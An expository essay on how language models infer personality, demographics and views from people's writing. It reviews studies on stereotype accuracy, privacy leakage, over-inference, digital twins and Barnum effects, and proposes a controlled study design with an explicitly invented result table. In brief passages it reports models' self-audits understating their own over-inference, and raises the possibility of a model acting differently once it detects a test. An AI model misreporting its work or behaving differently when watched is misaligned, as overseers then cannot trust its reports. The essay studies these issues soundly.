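Language models can estimate how people in general will answer a questionnaire, sometimes very well. In 2026 Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write two questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and the other on an astrology textbook. According to TherapyToronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*, GPT-4 also predicted the average answer to each question, and how answers to different questions would correlate, before 600 people filled in the questionnaires. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* puts the accuracy of the predictions at 0.71 for the DSM-5 questionnaire and 0.85 for the astrological one.

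If those figures are correlations across questions, they measure what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy. GPT-4 had no information about any of the 600 people, so its success can't be evidence that it understands individuals. It shows that a model could write an average profile like the one in the table without being given any data. The questions were new, but GPT-4's training data probably included the results of many similar ones.

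The astrological questionnaire's scales were not very consistent, meaning that traits astrologers group together did not go together in the participants' answers. Yet those answers predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as a standard Big Five questionnaire. This doesn't support astrology, because the participants were rating statements about themselves, and how someone rates a statement about trusting people, for example, is informative whatever the statement's source.

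Models predict some averages better than others. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4o answered a personality questionnaire as a sample of imaginary Spanish people. Its average neuroticism score was fairly close to those of real samples, but its average extraversion score was too low. ITEdgeNews reports that Monsa expects weaker results in other languages and cultures because most of the training data is in English and comes from Western countries. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) add that besides producing plausible scores, a model should reproduce how much people vary and how their traits are related.

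### Why comparing people doesn't remove group stereotypes

Researchers can avoid the inflated correlations by comparing people on one trait at a time. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes profile accuracy, which is how well a judge identifies the levels of different traits within one person, from trait accuracy, which is how well a judge ranks different people on one trait. Most research on Likes, phone data and language models measures trait accuracy, and predicting the average profile for everyone does not raise it.

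But a model can still do fairly well by recognising what group someone belongs to, as the fine-tuned model in the interview research may have done with the firefighters. Suppose women score half a standard deviation higher than men on agreeableness, in a sample with equal numbers of each. If a model works out only each person's sex, and gives every woman one score and every man a slightly lower one, its scores will correlate at 0.24 with the questionnaire scores. That is within the range of 0.22 to 0.33 that Peters and Matz found when GPT models read Facebook updates. Their models may well have used much more than sex, but we can't tell from the correlations alone. A model that also inferred age, occupation and education could reach a higher correlation.

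A researcher could calculate the correlation separately for women and men of similar age and occupation to see how much of it comes from differences between such groups. The researcher could also have the model write a profile from demographic facts alone and measure how much less accurate it is than the original profile.

### Who ChatGPT users are, according to Llama

A model may also assign someone to the wrong group. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, filtered out messages in which people declared facts such as their age, gender or religion. It then predicted the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from their remaining messages.

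| | Model's accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% (India) | 0.67 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% (male) | 0.30 |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% (25–34) | 0.20 |

The result for country is impressive, especially because the model had to name a country without knowing there were only four possibilities. But some of it may be echo, because the filter's instructions didn't mention where people live, and anyone who writes in Portuguese is likely to be Brazilian.

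Zaman and Garimella mainly report a weighted F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by the number of people in the class. On this measure, the model's lead over the baseline for gender looks much bigger, at 0.76 to 0.52. The baseline always answers "male", so it is right 66% of the time but has an F1 score of zero for women, which lowers its weighted average. That penalty is fair, but readers who see only the F1 scores could think the model made far fewer mistakes than the baseline.

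The mistakes were unevenly distributed. Of the 360 women, the model identified 181 correctly, classified 165 as men and gave no usable answer for the other 14. It mistook only 56 of the 697 men for women. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or above in the right age bracket.

To find out why, the researchers analysed 600 of the short explanations that the model wrote before its answers and found four recurring assumptions. The model treated technical topics as a sign that someone was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and an interest in modern software as a sign that they were young. A model's explanations don't always reflect what determined its answer, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the errors are consistent with these assumptions. When the model named a country outside the four, it chose the United States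 or the United Kingdom 113 times out of 124.

Zaman and Garimella overstate this pattern when they write that the model misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but the model placed only 113 in either country, so the rest must have received some other wrong answer.

Overall accuracy can hide errors like these. The 59 oldest users make up less than 6% of the sample, so a model that never recognised anyone over 44 could still be 94% accurate. The mix of people also affects the scores. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, 82% of them male, the weighted F1 score for gender rose to 0.88, although the model still recognised only 53% of the women. If the model had recognised women and men exactly as well as it did in the full sample, its accuracy would have risen from 76% to 82% just because the subgroup had a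 larger share of men.

Errors that follow a stereotype also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If a model makes random mistakes, some of its statements about a user will be wrong and others right. But if it misclassifies a woman who asks about Linux as a man, it may also misjudge her hobbies, family role and way of handling conflict, all in the same direction. Real inference would be most valuable for users like her, since the stereotype already describes the others fairly well.

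More text did little to correct the model. Its accuracy for gender was 73% after reading the first 5% of each history and 76% after reading all of it. For women, accuracy rose from 46% after a quarter of the history to 50% at the end. The remaining messages may have contained few clues, or the model may have kept interpreting them according to the same assumptions.

### When it is reasonable to guess from a group

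Stereotypes can be informative, and using them is a kind of inference. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) argue in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* that people's beliefs about groups are often accurate, and that this accuracy is among the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. Someone who has to guess what a person is like and knows only her occupation should use it. Cronbach cites evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. His formula predicts this result for judges who infer large differences between people from weak clues.

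An experiment by Charles Halbower, which Meehl describes, makes a good case for group averages. Halbower chose four common patterns of scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. For each pattern, he took five representative patients, had therapists describe them by sorting 154 statements from least to most fitting, and averaged the descriptions into a "recipe". He then tested the recipes on new patients. Several clinicians described the same patients after studying their test scores, and four clinicians described the clinic's average patient without seeing any scores. The table shows how well each description correlated with the one by the patient's own therapist:

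| Patient's score pattern | Average-patient description | Clinicians who read the test | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123′ | 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 27′ | 0.09 | 0.29 to 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 13′ | 0.32 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 87′ | 0.31 | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.68 |

The recipe beat every clinician, although it described each patient only as a typical member of a group. For the first patient, even the average-patient description beat the clinicians who had studied the test, probably because that patient had the most common score pattern in the clinic and so was quite similar to the average patient. The average-patient description did much worse for the other three patients.

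Each row is a single patient, so the exact figures mean little. The recipes also did better on four hospital patients, though by a smaller margin. Halbower had dropped statements that applied about equally to all patients, so the recipes couldn't have done better by repeating truisms.

This supports predicting from groups, but Halbower formed his groups from each patient's own answers to 550 questions. The equivalent for the teacher would be to compare her with people who write the same kinds of emails. Comparing her with everyone who shares her sex and occupation is closer to using the average-patient description.

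Whether a guess based on a person's occupation counts as skill depends on the baseline. Suppose that 65% of primary-school teachers are more patient than the average adult, and that a chatbot tells every one of them so. Half of all adults are more patient than average, so the chatbot has a skill of 0.3 compared with that baseline, but 0 compared with one that includes occupation. An advertiser who wants to reach patient people would care about the first figure, while a teacher, who already knows her job, would care about the second.

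The chatbot could therefore reasonably tell her that she is probably more patient than average, as long as it added that it was going by her job and would be wrong about one teacher in three. It couldn't claim to have seen patience in her messages. If the messages show her losing her temper with a class three times in a week, the chatbot should give them more weight than her job. The guess also wouldn't help a head teacher choose between her and a colleague.

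## Individual statements checked against the record

A chatbot that describes the teacher as patient because of her job may be right, even if nothing in her messages supports the claim. Researchers therefore check separately whether the evidence supports a statement and whether the statement is true. They check support by comparing the statement with what the model had read, but to check truth they need something it had not read, such as emails the teacher wrote without its help.

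### Support and truth

A statement can have either property without the other, as these four about the teacher illustrate:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages support it | "You rewrote an email to your landlord several times." | "You soften your complaints." (She is blunt with everyone except her landlord.) |
| Her messages don't support it | "You are patient with your pupils." (The model guessed this from her job.) | "You like quiet evenings at home." (She goes dancing most Fridays.) |

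A researcher needs to check both whether her messages support a statement and whether it is true. Her emails to her landlord support the statement about complaints, so a check for support alone would miss that it is false. The statement about patience is true, but a researcher who didn't check for support might wrongly credit the model with having learned it from her messages. The best evidence of inference is a true statement that follows from what she wrote but goes beyond it. The statement about complaints would have qualified if she had been as gentle with her bank as with her landlord.

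### Claims that go beyond three facts

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called MirageBench to measure how often models go beyond the evidence. They classify each of a model's claims as grounded, reasonable, stereotype or fabricated. MirageBench contains 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the models receive only three facts about each person, phrased as remarks the person might make to a chatbot. One is a kindergarten teacher who mentions a pupil learning to tie their shoes, a scarf he knitted for his girlfriend and a 500-pound deadlift.

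Twelve models carried out six tasks for every persona. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out 143,616 claims from the responses and classified each one by whether the three facts supported it. Stereotypes and fabrications, which the benchmark counts as over-inference, ranged from 35% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Models fabricated about three times as often as they stereotyped.

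| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 27.0% |

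Models over-inferred most when the remarks they were given contained the least information relevant to the task. Knowing that someone climbs is enough to choose a gift for him, but three casual remarks rarely reveal anything about a person's furniture. Of the six questions, the one about stress is the closest to a request for a psychological profile, and about 40% of the claims in the answers to it went beyond the evidence.

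The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues also asked the models simply to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain why, and the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. This may not be quite the same measure as over-inference, but it suggests that models can stay much closer to the evidence when asked to.

Models also over-inferred less about personas who defied the expectations of their job (37%), like the weightlifting kindergarten teacher, than about those who matched them (45%). The judge classified claims using only the three facts, so the hidden parts of the profiles shouldn't explain the difference. An unexpected fact may make a model less likely to fill in the rest with a stereotype.

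To check the judge, one person classified 400 of the claims without seeing its labels. The two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time (kappa 0.90) and on its exact class 90% of the time (kappa 0.86). With only one person classifying, the check couldn't show how much people would disagree about the classes. It also used claims the judge had already picked out, so it couldn't show whether the judge had missed some claims or split others in two. Models count claims very differently, with GPT-5.5 finding about 34 in each of its own responses and the judge finding 12.

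Each model audited its own responses for over-inference, and GPT-5.5 judged them too. Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to GPT-5.5, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The evidence is weak. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, and much of the correlation comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which reported rates of 13% and 20% when GPT-5.5 found 49% and 45%. Without those two, the correlation shrinks to −0.33. The audits were more useful for comparing responses by the same model. Given one response with an above-median rate of over-inference and one with a below-median rate, a model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

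The overall rates depend heavily on how Sun and colleagues designed the benchmark. Someone who asks a chatbot to describe a home it has never seen presumably knows the answer will be a guess, but the judge counts every invented detail as over-inference. It even counts the claim that a user is planning a weekend trip when the task is to plan one. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are therefore an upper bound.

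A claim can count as over-inference even if it is true. The judge separately recorded whether each claim matched the persona's full profile, but that reveals little when the person is invented. Sun and colleagues designed a third of the personas to fit stereotypes and a third to defy them, so the accuracy of a stereotyped guess depends partly on that choice.

In data from real users, only 9% of the notes that ChatGPT had saved about them were weakly supported or unsupported, a much lower figure. Dash and colleagues found that some of those notes were rated low only because the judging model couldn't see files that users had uploaded. But a saved note only has to record what someone said, whereas the models in MirageBench had to write something new from three facts. Describing someone's personality from months of chats falls somewhere between these two tasks, so neither figure is a good estimate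 for it.

Unsupported claims can also persist once a chatbot has saved them. In a small pilot with two personas, GPT-5.5 wrote that one had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the note after the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The model may have kept it partly because its instructions were to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them.

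### Asking the person

The obvious way to check a statement is to ask the person it describes. For *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), 18 people let a system read their last 200 emails. The system wrote statements about each person, gave each statement a confidence score, and revised earlier statements as it read more. Participants marked as correct 76% of the statements they judged.

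Some of these statements were specific, such as that a participant was annoyed by notifications from the website Academia.edu. Others would fit almost anyone with an email account, such as that a participant valued their privacy or knew that investments can lose money. The paper acknowledges that accurate statements are trivially easy to write. Two simpler versions of the system did about as well, at 73% and 74%. Like the study by Monteiro and colleagues, this one had no statements based on a stranger's data for comparison.

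The paper also describes the confidence scores as well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.17. (This version of the score counts only one of the two outcomes, so a confidence of 50% always scores 0.25.) But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24). The confidence scores therefore did very little to separate the true statements from the false ones.

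### Answers the model has never seen

Instead of relying on people's judgement of a profile, researchers can have them answer new questions and test whether a model predicts their answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. An AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, using a script that sociologists had written for another project, which began by asking for the person's life story. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of backgrounds and attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. GPT-4o read each transcript and predicted that person's answers.

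It chose exactly the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, when picking options at random would have been right 27% of the time. But participants themselves repeated their earlier answer only 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues corrected for this inconsistency by dividing the model's accuracy by each person's own:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's accuracy}}{\text{person's own consistency}} \approx \frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

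A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so adding the interviews closed about half of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency.

A perfect model could score above 1 on this measure. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If she is asked twice, her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.82). A score of 0.85 is therefore a little further from perfect than it looks.

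Answers held back from the model are strong evidence because, as with the predictions from Likes, subjective validation can't make a wrong prediction look right. Researchers can also compare each person's predictions with someone else's answers and see whether accuracy falls.

But a model may still find the answers in the interview. In a 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. For the remaining questions, they estimate that participants stated the answer in the interview about one time in ten and gave some basis for inferring it about four times in ten.

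When a model reduced each interview to bullet points before making predictions, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The predictions therefore came mostly from what people said about their lives rather than their choice of words, and they are little evidence that a model can infer someone's views from their writing style.

In the revision, Claude Opus 5.5 made the predictions and scored 69.4%, hardly better than GPT-4o's original 68.85%, although the two figures cover slightly different questions. Adding people's answers to other survey questions to the interviews raised Opus 5.5's accuracy by about three points.

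### Digital twins

Researchers often use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers on behalf of a particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Of these people, 1,784 took part in at least one of 19 new studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

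Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance expressed as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
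|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Judged by accuracy, the 500 answers added almost nothing to the demographic facts. They did raise the correlation, but at 0.197 a twin would put only about 56 of 100 pairs of people in the right order. (The correlation is above zero even for a model that knew nothing about the person because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

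A twin can get better at ranking people without predicting their answers much more accurately. On the question of how little control people felt they had, the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

The correlation of 0.78 that Park and colleagues originally reported for Big Five traits does not necessarily contradict these results. As Peng and colleagues point out, it was calculated across questions for each participant, so a model could do well by knowing the average profile. In the 2026 revision, demographic facts alone produced a correlation of 0.73, yet the typical error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than giving everyone the average scores. Using interviews and survey answers together cut the error to 0.47, so the model had learned something about individuals, though much less than a correlation of 0.86 would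 suggest.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed this advantage. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the people's answers and the models' predictions, which left only how each person differed from others. In four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues, the predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in these differences, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.14 to 0.33. In every dataset, the other participants' average answers predicted a person's answers more accurately than the model did. Ahn and colleagues also found six earlier papers that had compared predictions with individuals' answers to several questions, and none had reported how the model compared with this average.

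However, the models' predictions contained some information about individuals. The predictions explained 4.4% of the variance, but when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to another person in the same study, that share fell to at most 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

To find out how much more a model could have predicted, they used a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

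$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{general tendency} + \text{question-specific difference} + \text{noise}$$

A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others made up 6.4% of the variation around the average answers, and the model captured about a third of that. Question-specific differences made up 54.8%, and the model captured about a tenth of them. The remaining 38.8% was noise, which no model could predict. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of the question-specific differences, so most of what the model missed was stable enough to predict.

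The model did much better on ten questions that asked whether people supported particular policies. The question-specific differences it captured accounted for 13.4% of the variation on those questions, compared with only 0.4% on 29 others. Someone's earlier answers about politics are more relevant to a new question about policy than to most other things. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues got better results, since a life story covers many of the subjects in a survey of backgrounds and attitudes. For the same reason, a chatbot might predict the teacher's views on school funding well and her reaction to a hidden hotel fee badly.

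The models may also have failed to use some of the information they were given. In two of the datasets, a simple regression based on the same personal records explained 9.0% and 15.4% of the variance, while the language models explained 4.4% and 5.3%. The regression had an advantage, though, because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both explained less of the variance than GPT-4.1 in the data from Peng and colleagues. Fine-tuning a model on human answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers do, but the added variation was mostly wrong, and the model captured fewer of the question-specific differences than before. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, that twins could reproduce the average results of experiments while providing little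 information about which individuals differed from the average. Such twins can look realistic when judged by averages, because shuffling their answers among people would leave every average unchanged.

Most digital twins have far more relevant information than a chatbot that has only read someone's posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had GPT-4 and three open models read Facebook users' posts and fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as those users. Reading the posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate than the models' default answers. The models had particular trouble with people who had unusually high or low scores, often placing them near the middle. When GPT-4 received a person's real trait scores instead of posts, it could turn them into fairly consistent answers, so it probably struggled mainly with inferring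 the traits from the posts. All four models are old, and current ones may do better.

The strongest recent evidence in favour of twins comes from the 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper. Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The revision repeated this comparison with Claude Opus 5.5. When the model was given only demographic facts, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and its default answers 75% of the time. When it was given interviews and survey answers, it matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the default answers 64% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. A current model with hours of relevant information can therefore do more than give generic answers.

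### What people say and what they do

Survey answers are self-reports, so a model could correctly predict that the teacher will call herself generous even if she never gives anything away.

Park and colleagues could compare words with behaviour because their participants also played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The revision reports the average error of different predictions on a scale from 0 to 1:

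| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.39 |
| The sample's average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Model with demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Model with the interview | 0.28 |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices on the other occasion | 0.21 |

The interviews clearly improved predictions of people's attitudes but not of their choices. People were consistent enough across the two occasions that a model with the right information could have predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice would. Opus 5.5 instead tended to predict choices closer to the ones that would earn the player the most money.

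A smaller model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on the participants' answers reduced the error to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same prediction. A model can beat the sample average in this table without distinguishing between people, because the median, rather than the mean, is the single guess with the smallest average error.

Economic games cover only a small part of how people behave. The sums are small, and few everyday decisions come with such explicit rules. Online shopping records capture more natural behavior. *OPeRA* (2025) is a dataset of shoppers' actions, with descriptions of the shoppers and their reasons for acting. *Customer-R1* (2025) has a model predict a shopper's next action and counts the prediction as correct only if every detail matches, including any text the shopper types.

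When a prediction has to match a shopper's next action exactly, it can't be interpreted generously. But that action depends heavily on the page the shopper is viewing, and many people would click the same button. To show that a model's predictions reflect something specific to a particular shopper, researchers would have to compare them with the predictions it makes when given someone else's description.

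## A study design that separates the explanations

Years before ChatGPT existed, the psychologist Barry Beyerstein proposed a test for astrologers, palm readers and other character readers, which is quoted in Skepticality's *Forer effect*. A reader describes many clients, and the tester replaces the names with codes. Every client then reads all the descriptions and picks the one that fits best. If the descriptions contain enough about individuals, clients should pick their own more often than they would by chance.

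The test controls well for generic appeal. Suppose 60 clients each try to pick their own description from the same set of 60. If they all guess, one on average will be right, and four correct choices would be significant at the 5% level. If one description is so flattering that everybody picks it, exactly one client will be right, which is no better than guessing.

But a chatbot could pass Beyerstein's test through giveaways or repetition alone. The test also relies on people's view of themselves, as Skepticality points out. A researcher can keep Beyerstein's comparison and add a control for each problem.

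### Answers first, profile later

Suppose the researcher recruits 200 chatbot users, including the teacher. Public chat logs would not be enough, because the researcher could not ask the people in them to fill in a questionnaire. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality-style profiles from two anonymised collections of chatbot conversations, and acknowledges that the users did not provide those conversations for psychological assessment.

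Before the model reads anything, each target completes a Big Five questionnaire and names an acquaintance who has known them for at least a year. The target also answers 20 questions about facts the model will not receive, such as whether they raised their last complaint on the same day the problem arose. The researcher has already tested the questions on other people and kept those that split them about evenly, so guessing gets 50% right. The acquaintance answers the same 20 questions about the target.

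The questions should cover decisions as well as habits and traits, because a model may do well on one and badly on another. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. GPT-5 then predicted how each person would answer 25 dilemmas. It scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always giving the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. The same interviews did help GPT-5 recover people's Myers-Briggs types.

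The questionnaire has to come before the profile because reading a profile can change how people describe themselves. In 1974 Delaney and Woodyard gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and "change" (a liking for new experiences). They then answered selected items from a personality questionnaire. According to Dickson and Kelly, those who read the "high" profile rated themselves significantly higher on these traits than those who read the "low" one. It isn't clear whether they also behaved differently.

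Something similar seems to happen with star signs. *The effect of horoscopes on women’s relationships* describes research in which people born under supposedly extraverted signs reported being more extraverted, but only if they knew some astrology.

Even a small effect of this kind could ruin a study. Suppose a model's trait scores are unrelated to people's personalities, but each standard deviation in the model's score shifts the reader's own questionnaire score by 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction. The two sets of scores will then correlate at

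$$r = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.2$$

which is as high as some of the correlations that researchers have reported for language models.

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, 20 office workers rated their own communication style before they saw a profile that a model had written from their chats and meetings. When they compared the two, they adopted the model's score in 31 of 411 reviews and chose a compromise in another 42. The paper interprets many of these changes as people correcting their own mistakes, which is plausible because the profile quoted things they had actually said. But the study can't rule out suggestion, because nobody received a false profile with equally convincing quotations. The researcher should therefore compare the model's scores with people's original answers.

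### Writing the real profile

The model reads 5,000 words that the target wrote before joining the study, along with the target's age, sex and job. It works in a fresh session without stored memory, account details, web access or feedback from the target. It then writes ten statements about the target in about 150 words.

The researcher keeps the questionnaire out of this session because the model could repeat its answers. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote descriptions of people from questionnaire results, and the descriptions closely matched some of the questionnaire's items. For the same reason, the researcher drops any held-back question that the target's text already answers.

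The instructions should read like an ordinary request, because a model that detects a test for Barnum statements might avoid them only during the test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave models classic psychology experiments in two versions, one that named the experiment and one that presented the same task as a routine exercise. The instructions should follow the second version, although a model may still detect that it is being tested.

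### Four profiles to compare with it

The teacher will read the real profile and four controls. One control is a profile the model wrote for another target of the same sex and a similar age. If the researcher uses every real profile exactly once as another target's control, the real profiles and the strangers' profiles are the same 200 texts. The two sets can't differ on average in length, tone or flattery, so any difference in their average scores must come from whether the profiles were written about the targets they are presented for.

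A generic favourable profile is the same, or nearly the same, for everyone. The researcher can build it from statements that at least 80% of a separate group accept as true of themselves, the standard Hyman and his students used.

For the demographic profile, the model follows the same instructions but receives only the target's age, sex and job. A model may use these facts badly, which would make the real profile look better than it should. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 demographic facts about the people they had interviewed, it predicted 60.4% of their survey answers, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the sample's most common answer. A smaller model that they had trained on other participants' answers reached 62.2% with demographic facts.

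A baseline that doesn't use a language model is therefore worth adding. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) predicts that people in one half of its sample will answer as people with the same demographics did in the other half. If a narrow demographic group can't supply a prediction, the method uses a broader group.

The remaining control only restates what the target disclosed. The model lists the passages behind each statement in the real profile, then rewrites those passages without drawing any conclusions. Someone then checks the restatement for inferences. For example, if the real profile describes the teacher as softening her complaints, the restatement includes only the fact that she rewrote an email to her landlord several times. Both use the same passages because otherwise the real profile could do better just by including more relevant facts.

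### Matching length, tone and flattery

Each of the five profiles has ten statements, is about 150 words long, and addresses the reader as "you". Length alone may affect ratings. In the study by Sguerra and colleagues, the musical profiles that scored highest were also the longest, averaging 638 characters. The model that wrote the real profiles should also rewrite the generic ones, so that both kinds sound alike.

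People who don't know the targets rate how flattering each statement is. The researcher prepares several generic profiles as controls, from mildly to very flattering, and gives each target the one closest in favourability to their real profile. Adjusting the controls is better than adjusting the real profile, because softening the real one could remove its best inferences, such as the one about complaints.

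Besides matching on average, the profiles should contain similar numbers of unflattering statements. Dickson and Kelly cite two studies, by Weisberg in 1970 and by Marks and Kammann in 1980, which found that people's acceptance of a negative statement depended on whether the rest of the profile was positive or negative. Restated facts about emails and lesson plans will always be more neutral than praise, so ratings of the restatement are hard to compare with those of the other profiles.

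Targets and acquaintances read versions of the profiles without jobs, hobbies and other identifying details. *Stories of Your Life as Others* used one model to remove biographical facts from personality descriptions and another to check that none remained. The restatement can't be edited this way because it consists of such facts. The teacher will know at once that it is about her, so she reads it last.

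### Who must not know what

| Who | Task | What they must not know |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Rates the statements in all five profiles | Which profile is which |
| Acquaintance | Answers the 20 questions, then rates the profiles | Which profile is which, and the target's answers |
| Scorer | Answers the 20 questions using one profile | What kind of profile it is, and the target's answers |
| Model | Writes the profiles | The questionnaire, the held-back answers and the purpose of the study |

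Scorers make it possible to compare very different profiles on the same scale. A scorer who has never met the teacher reads one of her profiles, with the job and hobbies left in, and answers the 20 questions about the person described. No one scores two profiles of the same person. Scorers may use only what the profile states. Otherwise, a perceptive scorer could read about the landlord's email, work out that the teacher softens her complaints, and give the restatement credit for that inference. If the profile doesn't favour either answer to a question, the scorer leaves it blank, and it counts as half right.

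Su and colleagues also guarded against hindsight by having Claude Opus 5.5 search each interview for evidence about each dilemma without seeing the person's answer or GPT-5's prediction. Where it found related evidence, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's answer less often than the majority's choice did. A scorer who already knew the answers might have found the same passages convincing.

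After the ratings, the researcher asks the targets which profiles they think the model based on their messages, and why. If many cite details such as a pupil or a half-marathon, some giveaways remain in the profiles.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each control should score on the held-back questions, compared with the real profile, if a single explanation accounted for everything:

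| Explanation | Stranger's profile | Generic profile | Demographic profile | Restated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic appeal | Same (about 50%) | Same (about 50%) | Same (about 50%) | Same (about 50%) |
| Stereotype | Slightly lower | Lower | Same | Lower |
| Repetition | Lower | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Real inference | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Generic appeal can raise the targets' ratings, but it can't help a scorer answer questions on which people split evenly. If it were the whole explanation, targets would also rate the generic profile about as accurate as the real one. A stereotyped profile would do slightly worse when paired with a stranger of the target's age and sex, because the stranger might have a different job.

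In practice, a real profile probably benefits from all four, so the sizes of the gaps matter as well as their direction.

### An invented result

The figures in this table are invented. Targets gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. "Individuality" means how well the profile distinguishes the target from other people.

| Profile | Accuracy rating | Individuality rating | Held-back questions right |
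|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Stranger's | 4.7 | 4.0 | 52% |
| Generic | 5.8 | 2.9 | 50% |
| Demographic | 5.2 | 3.5 | 55% |
| Restated facts | 6.4 | 5.1 | 52% |

The model's profile received slightly lower accuracy ratings than the generic profile, which was written for nobody in particular. It was rated much higher than the generic profile on individuality, but the restatement, which contains no inference, scored higher still on that measure.

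On the held-back questions, the real profile beat every control. Its smallest lead was 8 points, over the demographic profile. If the standard deviation of this lead across targets was 14 points, the standard error is 14/√200, or about 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 10 points.

The real profile could still have scored higher than the others by combining stereotypes with restated facts. The demographic profile scored 5 points above guessing, and the restatement scored 2 points above. Together they would gain about 7 points if they never helped with the same question, and less if they did. The real profile scored 13 points above guessing, and inference best explains the remaining 6 or so.

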